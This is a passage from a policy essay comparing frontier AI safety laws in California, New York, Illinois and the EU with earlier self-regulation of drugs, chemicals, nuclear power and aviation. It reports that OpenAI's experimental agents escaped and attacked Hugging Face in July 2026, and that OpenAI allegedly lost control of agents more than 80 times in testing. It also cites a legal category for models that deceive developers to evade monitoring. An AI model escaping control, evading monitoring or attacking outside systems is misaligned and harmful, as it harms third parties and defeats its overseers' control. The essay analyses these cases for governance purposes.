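- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the part outsiders played.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
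- They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework, though the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish some basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

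The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside testers. The act does not set the level of any threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

SB 53 leaves the design of safeguards to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and later laws can use. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the legislature chose this approach because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed.

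But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also makes precise promises riskier. Under SB 53, a court might have to settle a dispute over what a framework requires, like the one between the Midas Project and OpenAI, and a company can avoid that by drafting its next framework more loosely. Stelling and colleagues had already found that many frameworks were vague.

### Weakening a framework within the law

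Suppose a large developer's framework bars the release of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have tried for 200 hours to get past its filters and failed. In March, tests show that a new model could provide such help. The outside testers get past its filters after 40 hours.

If the company releases the model on 31 March, it breaks its framework, and the attorney general can sue. Instead, the board changes the framework on 1 April so that a release requires only that the chief executive judge the filters adequate. The chief executive does so, and the model goes on sale the next day. On 1 May the company publishes the new framework and explains that it made the change because a rival already sells a similar model.

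The company has probably complied with SB 53:

1. It has a framework and followed the version in force on the day of release.
2. It published the change and a justification within 30 days, as the act requires. The justification need not be a good one, and no official can reject it.
3. If its report of 2 April summarised the test results honestly, the public could learn that the filters had failed.

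The timing leaves some legal risk because outsiders could read only the old framework until 1 May. If the company claimed during those weeks to be following its framework, the claim might be misleading. A court might also refuse to recognise a framework that nobody outside the company had seen. Publishing the new text on 1 April would avoid both problems.

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is doubtful that the act applied to that policy, but Anthropic would have met the act's procedure anyway, because it published the new version with its reasons. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore put its minimum commitments in the document the law requires and its more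 ambitious promises in another. A regulator could reply that any document setting out how a company manages catastrophic risk is a framework under the act's definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and imposes nearly the same framework duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The weakened framework in the example would probably be lawful in New York too, because the company would have 30 days to publish the change.

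New York's law differs mainly in how it is administered. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers share the office's costs. These developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with their ownership and contact details. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules and consider new reporting requirements, so it may close some gaps without a new act. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first, but private citizens cannot sue.

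Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, beginning in 2028, with rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the penalties match New York's. An auditor who finds a breach gives the attorney general evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company. But the audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor who examined the company in the example might report that it had done everything required.

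### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, specifies more of what developers must do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what is in the company's own framework.

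The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They must assess four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

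Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the act's duties and show the Commission how they do so.

Companies that sign still choose their own risk levels, so the EU has not set a common one either. But in Europe, the AI Office could ask whether the developer in the example, whose filters failed after 40 hours, had really reduced the risk, and a new framework would not settle the question. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Commission could order stronger safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

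| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or by the Commission's decision |
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Duty to reduce risk whatever the framework | No | No | Yes |
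| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million penalty would be 0.002 per cent of revenue. A company could treat the California penalty as a cost of releasing a model early, although a lawsuit would also expose its internal files and damage its reputation.

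As of December 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers for only four months. It would normally have to ask a company for information and hear its defence before imposing a fine, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will use this power.

### Capable models that fall below the threshold

The American laws depend on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but better training methods are letting developers build frontier models with less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train Claude models.

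Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under SB 53, because "most" suggests that a few models exceeded the threshold, and it takes only one to bring a company under the act. But the main duties apply to "frontier models", not to everything a frontier developer makes. Suppose a large developer has one model above the threshold and another, more capable, that it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. For the second model the rules are as follows:

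| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Framework, in California and New York | No |
| Published risk assessments at release, in California and New York | No |
| Incident reports, in California and New York | No, though California encourages them |
| Protection for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, in California | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, in the EU | Yes |

The whistleblower section of the Californian law covers "foundation models" of any size. A safety researcher could therefore warn the attorney general about the smaller model, even though the company had no duty to report the same danger.

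The numbers may not be quite comparable. SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and Kaplan may have counted differently. The broader problem remains if the methods keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds in a year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations one year can be matched the next year by one that takes 10^26, which the law doesn't cover. The 1925 drug convention missed benzoylmorphine in a similar way, except that manufacturers chose that drug to avoid the list, whereas developers have good commercial reasons to train models more cheaply.

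Lawmakers chose a fixed threshold because it is simple and companies can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. When California debated SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, critics warned that such a threshold would eventually catch routine models and miss smaller ones with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which models qualify. The legislature would have to pass any change. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself and can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable.

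### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
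- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last could plausibly have applied. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the attack would have triggered the reporting rules in any of the three states. Regulators would want to hear about a near miss such as this one. An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents, but lawmakers narrowed several categories to cases that caused harm.

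New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its act lists the same four kinds. The EU code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the EU rules mainly concern models on the European market, and it is unclear whether they cover an experimental one.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, regards the narrower law as a mistake. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed.

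### Lawsuits under older laws

The most important case so far rests mainly on laws that predate AI. In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But an unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part.

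The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and did not follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

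The suit shows how a voluntary promise can acquire legal force. No law obliged OpenAI to promise constant oversight, but California's unfair competition law forbids businesses to deceive the public about what they do. Although the penalty is only $2,500 per violation, courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total could far exceed the maximum under SB 53. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. The state has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, and a court can then order the company to remove the danger.

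The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and, according to the complaint, received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. That is one side's account, but it suggests that officials who rely on a company's own disclosures, even under subpoena, will learn less than an inspector with access to its records.

The US Federal Trade Commission has similar powers over deceptive business practices and has used them against broken privacy promises. In 2012 Facebook settled the Commission's charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that settlement. A regulator could treat safety pledges in the same way, though it would have to show that the deception mattered to customers. That is easier to show for a promise to protect their data than for a promise to test models for biological weapons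 risks.

Wording matters more in these cases than it did for morphine shipments. If a company claims to monitor every test and does not, it has made a false statement of fact. If it promises that it "will aim to" keep redactions to a minimum, a plaintiff has to show that it never meant to try. A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it is hard to accuse of deception, so Anthropic's revision would be a weak basis for such a claim.

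Investors can also sue. Under a federal securities rule called Rule 10b-5, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and that they lost money as a result. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. But courts often treat ethical commitments as aspirations. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017 because the code did not guarantee that he would follow it. A safety framework is usually more specific than a code of ethics, and investors would have a stronger case if a company claimed to have run a test that it never ran. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to the people the model harmed.

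### Washington and the states

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some of these laws could face challenges under the order. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the government can still ask a judge to strike one down, for example for burdening trade between states.

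Congress could override the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, frontier developers would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would have replaced the states' power to enforce company frameworks with federal checks more frequent than Illinois's. Whether that was a good trade depends on what power the auditors would have had to act on their findings.

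Democrats did well in the November midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### Proposals to set the content

In November 2026 Dario Amodei outlined a federal law that would go well beyond making companies follow their own frameworks. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. After a company developed a much stronger model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

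Under such a law, the company in the example could not solve its problem by editing a document. The evaluators would know about the failed filters, and the government would decide whether the work could continue. The waiting period would also apply to every developer at once. At least within the United States, this would address Anthropic's complaint that a company pausing alone loses ground to careless rivals.

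David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies were seeking rules that would protect them from competition. His objection has some merit, because Anthropic has begun admitting outside evaluators and a law requiring them would burden it less than its rivals. Companies that help write the technical standards can also shape them to suit their own methods. But the plan's harshest measures would fall on the leading companies, and a 60-day wait would give smaller competitors time to catch up. Much depends on whom the law would cover. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most start-ups, while a duty on everyone who trains a large model would strengthen Sacks's objection.

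California lawmakers introduced several bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that companies may spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models in that research. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that one of the bills would station independent safety auditors inside the companies. Mowshowitz supports AB 1 and SB 27, but says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

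## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The failure of one soft promise is evidence about another only if both share whatever made the first one fail. The drug trade of 1912 and today's AI industry share at least five features.

| Feature | Manufactured drugs, 1912 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Germany made most of the cocaine, and one firm dominated its heroin trade | Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and fewer build the leading models |
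| Commercial interest | Germany would not sacrifice a profitable industry | A long pause could cost a company its lead |
| Fear of outsiders | Peru and Bolivia might start making cocaine | Careless developers might set the pace |
| Secrecy | Germany objected to publishing heroin figures | Companies redact reports and reveal little about their safeguards |
| Who wrote the promise | Governments with drug industries to protect | The companies themselves |

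These five similarities help explain why both sets of promises were weak. They do not show that the AI promises will fail, because all five were still true of the drug trade in the early 1930s, when diversion from licensed factories fell steeply. By then each export needed a certificate, and a board was comparing governments' figures.

Having few producers may even help. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, draw on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Most members of a large group wait for somebody else to provide a shared benefit, but a member of a small group may value the benefit enough to contribute more than its share.

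### States and companies

In 1912 states promised to control other people's conduct, while an AI developer promises to control its own. That should make the AI promise easier to keep. The Dutch government had to find out what the Naarden factory was doing, but OpenAI can read its own logs. Even so, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped.

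Self-regulation also removes a layer of scrutiny. The executives who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release depend on the revenue from it, whereas an official who licensed a heroin factory did not normally share in its profits.

However, California can sue OpenAI, whereas no court could have heard a case against Germany for failing to control its cocaine factories without Germany's consent. This makes the AI pledges easier to enforce, at least against companies that operate where a government is willing to act. It helps little with developers in countries whose governments are unwilling.

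An agreement between governments, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, would be a closer match for the control clause. That treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must address the risks that private companies' AI poses in these areas, but may do so either by applying the treaty's own rules to companies or by taking other suitable measures. The control clause offered a similar choice between licensing factories and listing them. Unlike the 1912 convention, the new treaty requires its members to report regularly to a standing conference of the parties.

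### Weighing drugs and measuring danger

The Permanent Central Board could add up a country's morphine, subtract medical use and exports, and ask about the rest. Nobody can do this with a model's ability to find software flaws, because the world has no fixed need for that ability and a hospital's security staff use the same skill as its attackers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes a related point about borrowing from medicine and aviation: people agree less about what an AI test should measure than about airworthiness standards or the outcome that decides whether a drug trial has succeeded.

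So an AI board with the same powers would have a harder job. But the calculations used for drugs were not possible in 1912 either, because governments did not yet collect the figures. AI regulators could settle on a rough measure, such as the hours skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards. It would capture only part of the danger, but it would let them compare companies.

Another difference, which is harder to overcome, is that a model can be copied without limit by anyone who holds it. Addicts used up the heroin that escaped from Naarden, so closing the factory eventually reduced the supply, but closing an AI company would not remove any copies of a model that had been stolen or published. The League could let 100 tonnes escape and still recover control of the lawful trade, whereas a similar delay with a dangerous model might make the loss of control permanent.

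### Learning from failure

Drug harms recurred for decades, which gave the League time to correct its mistakes. It learned from Naarden that certificates were not enough without limits on production, and from benzoylmorphine that its list was too short. Many safety laws were likewise passed in response to harm. Wildeford gives the example of Pennsylvania, which passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. He argues that it may not be possible to learn from failures this way with AI, since the first serious one could harm billions of people.

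That argument applies to some AI dangers more than others. The break-ins of 2026 were repeated and at least partly visible, and within months California lawmakers had introduced bills to tighten the rules. Regulators can learn from cyberattacks that do limited damage, much as they did from Naarden. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, they might not get another chance to fix the rules.

Learning also requires someone to collect the lessons. Aviation law requires airlines and others to report safety occurrences, including events that could have endangered an aircraft but did no harm. California's list of reportable AI incidents mostly covers events that have already caused harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a similar gap in the companies' own policies, which concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how companies would respond together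 if prevention failed. Mengesha thinks this is because everyone would share the benefits of such preparation while only a few would pay for it.

### Years and months

The control clause took almost eight years to bind the main manufacturers, and import certificates became compulsory more than sixteen years after the convention was signed. AI promises gained legal force faster. Two and a half years after the first White House pledges, California began to penalise large developers that break their own frameworks.

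But morphine in 1928 was the same substance as in 1912. AI systems, as Wildeford observes, often go from random guessing to superhuman results on a task within two or three years, so a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect. The drug industry also changed its products when it had a reason to, as benzoylmorphine shows, but only occasionally.

States needed a new treaty to repair the control clause, whereas a company can strengthen its framework in a day. It can weaken the framework just as quickly, so the advantage of speed depends on whether anyone outside the company is pressing for the stronger version.

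### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care, a safety programme run by chemical companies, is a good test of promises without penalties because outsiders could measure the results. It began in Canada in 1985, after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

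American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. King and Lenox used these reports from 3,606 facilities for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

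The companies that joined were dirtier than average by this measure, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up only among non-members.

It is safer to conclude that members improved no faster than non-members, although they had promised to keep improving, than to conclude that the programme made them worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That check relied on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully.

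King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined a shared code for protection. The code makes good and bad performers look alike, and after an accident a company can say that it followed accepted practice. An AI company with a published framework could benefit in the same way.

Not everyone thinks penalties were essential. A US government inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, cited research that credited the programme's success to peer pressure, with executives from leading firms pressing those that lagged behind at industry meetings. King and Lenox's emissions data do not show that this worked in the early 1990s. The association later added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

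### Reactors and aircraft

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that industry groups were key to making both safer. In both industries, however, a government regulator backed the voluntary scheme.

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The oil spill commission described how it worked some thirty years later:

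1. A team of about twenty people, some on loan from other companies, inspects each nuclear site every two years. The whole process takes five to six weeks.
2. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown.
3. Once a year, its president reveals every grade to the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it on the spot.
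4. The industry's insurer sees the grades and charges better plants less.
5. If INPO finds serious problems, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator.

The system's decisive test was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors from 1984 onwards reported problems that included staff asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response and kept pressing. It could supply the knowledge, but only the regulator could legally order a shutdown, which it did. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

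Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, and the oil spill commission reports a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents. The regulator and insurers also inspected plants, so INPO was not the only possible cause. Critics have asked whether an industry-funded institute can judge the industry impartially. The campaign group Project On Government Oversight concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the regulator, too, had failed, letting significant safety problems persist for nearly twenty years.

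Nuclear companies also faced less competition than AI developers do, so aviation may be a better guide. In the 1950s American airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year, and only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly. By 1991 there were ten to twenty times as many flights but four or five major accidents a year. An airline could not easily profit from a rival's crash, because the crash frightened its own passengers too.

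The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets engineers employed by companies such as Boeing approve some technical data on its behalf. This gives the regulator expertise it could not afford to hire. But after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators faulted the FAA for delegating too much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing.

### What the working schemes had

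| Scheme | Who checked | What a laggard faced |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 drug convention | Nobody | Complaints from other governments |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company, on itself | Pressure from peers; expulsion in theory |
| INPO | Staff and engineers from other companies | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a shutdown |
| American civil aviation | The FAA, with manufacturers' engineers | Loss of permission to fly |
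| Drug treaties of 1925 and 1931 | A board, using governments' returns | Public criticism, then an embargo |

The schemes that worked had well-informed checkers and a penalty that members could not escape by leaving. A nuclear company that resigned from INPO would still have faced the regulator and would probably have lost its insurance. A state that neglected the 1912 convention faced no such checks or penalty. King and Lenox similarly suggested, from their study of the chemical industry, that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

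Nuclear companies also had a direct financial stake in one another's conduct. Reddy, a blogger on AI liability, explains that the US Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant. AI developers share a reputation, but they do not have to pay for one another's accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI accidents, ideally through an insurer that the few leading developers own together. Trout is affiliated with an AI insurance company, but he concedes that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, and he does not expect such a scheme to form unless governments require it.

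It also matters who writes the standards. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association and the industry's main lobbyist, drew up drilling standards that the government then adopted as regulations. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety cultures and regulation, not to the nature of drilling. A law that asks AI companies to supply its technical content could have similar problems.

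AI has the beginnings of an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House pledges, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The Forum's announced aims included standardised tests and identifying good practice. Inspecting members and grading them in front of their rivals would go much further. It might also be harder than at nuclear plants, which use a few known designs at fixed sites, because AI methods change quickly and developers guard them closely.

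### The case for a weak promise as a first step

A mild promise can attract parties that would refuse a strict one. The 1912 convention grew from twelve signatories to nearly sixty members, and the League of Nations could ask them for statistics and promote a certificate that the treaty did not mention. Later treaties kept the convention's principle that a country's drug factories were a legitimate concern of other countries.

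Wildeford sees the same pattern in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations before the government made many of them mandatory. Companies can learn which measures work before a law requires them. He argues that AI pledges are at an early stage of the same process, and California's law supports his argument. The state was able to require companies to write and follow safety frameworks partly because several already had them.

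A pledge can also matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what careful firms in the same industry do. If most AI developers test for biological weapons risks, a developer that skips the tests may find it harder to defend itself. But if the common practice is poor, a company that follows it can argue that it was as careful as everyone else. King and Lenox suspected chemical firms of seeking this protection.

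### The case that weak promises displace law

Companies may make modest promises to avoid strict laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether this works in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

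That last finding is a problem for defenders of weak promises. They value mild terms because these attract almost everyone, but near-universal membership also does the most to reassure people who might otherwise demand a law. The experiments were about pollution, and people may be harder to reassure about AI.

Real cases support this. When political opposition blocked American regulation of toxic coal ash, the electricity companies offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In finance, a voluntary programme begun in 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the agency in charge ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed".

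The 1912 convention also gave governments a reason to wait. Balfour used that reason in 1917, while British morphine was still going to Japan. He might have found another excuse without the convention, but the unfinished agreement gave him a respectable one. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which presents an economic model of how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another, likewise finds that self-regulation causes delays, although it saves administrative costs.

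### Telling the two apart

A promise meant as a first step can have the same wording as one meant to delay, so the evidence has to come from later events. Useful evidence includes whether the parties tighten or loosen the promise after a failure, and whether lawmakers build on it or cite it as a reason to do nothing. It also helps to see whether outsiders learn more over time.

By these tests the control clause looked like a delaying tactic in 1917 and a first step in 1922. Its wording was the same, but by 1922 the peace treaties had bound the main producers to the convention, and a League committee had started asking them questions and had drawn up a model certificate.

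The evidence from AI is mixed. Three American states have turned company frameworks into legal duties, and OpenAI now supports strengthening one of these laws that it once opposed. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the White House accord of September 2026 has weaker wording than the Seoul commitments. If federal politicians use the accord to argue against the state laws, it will have displaced regulation, whatever its signatories intended.

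Researchers could test part of this by repeating Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with AI pledges, showing some legislators the accord and others nothing, then asking both groups whether they support compulsory audits. Testing whether pledges change companies' behaviour would be harder. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American law made both report their emissions in the same way. No equivalent record of AI incidents covers companies both inside and outside the pledges.
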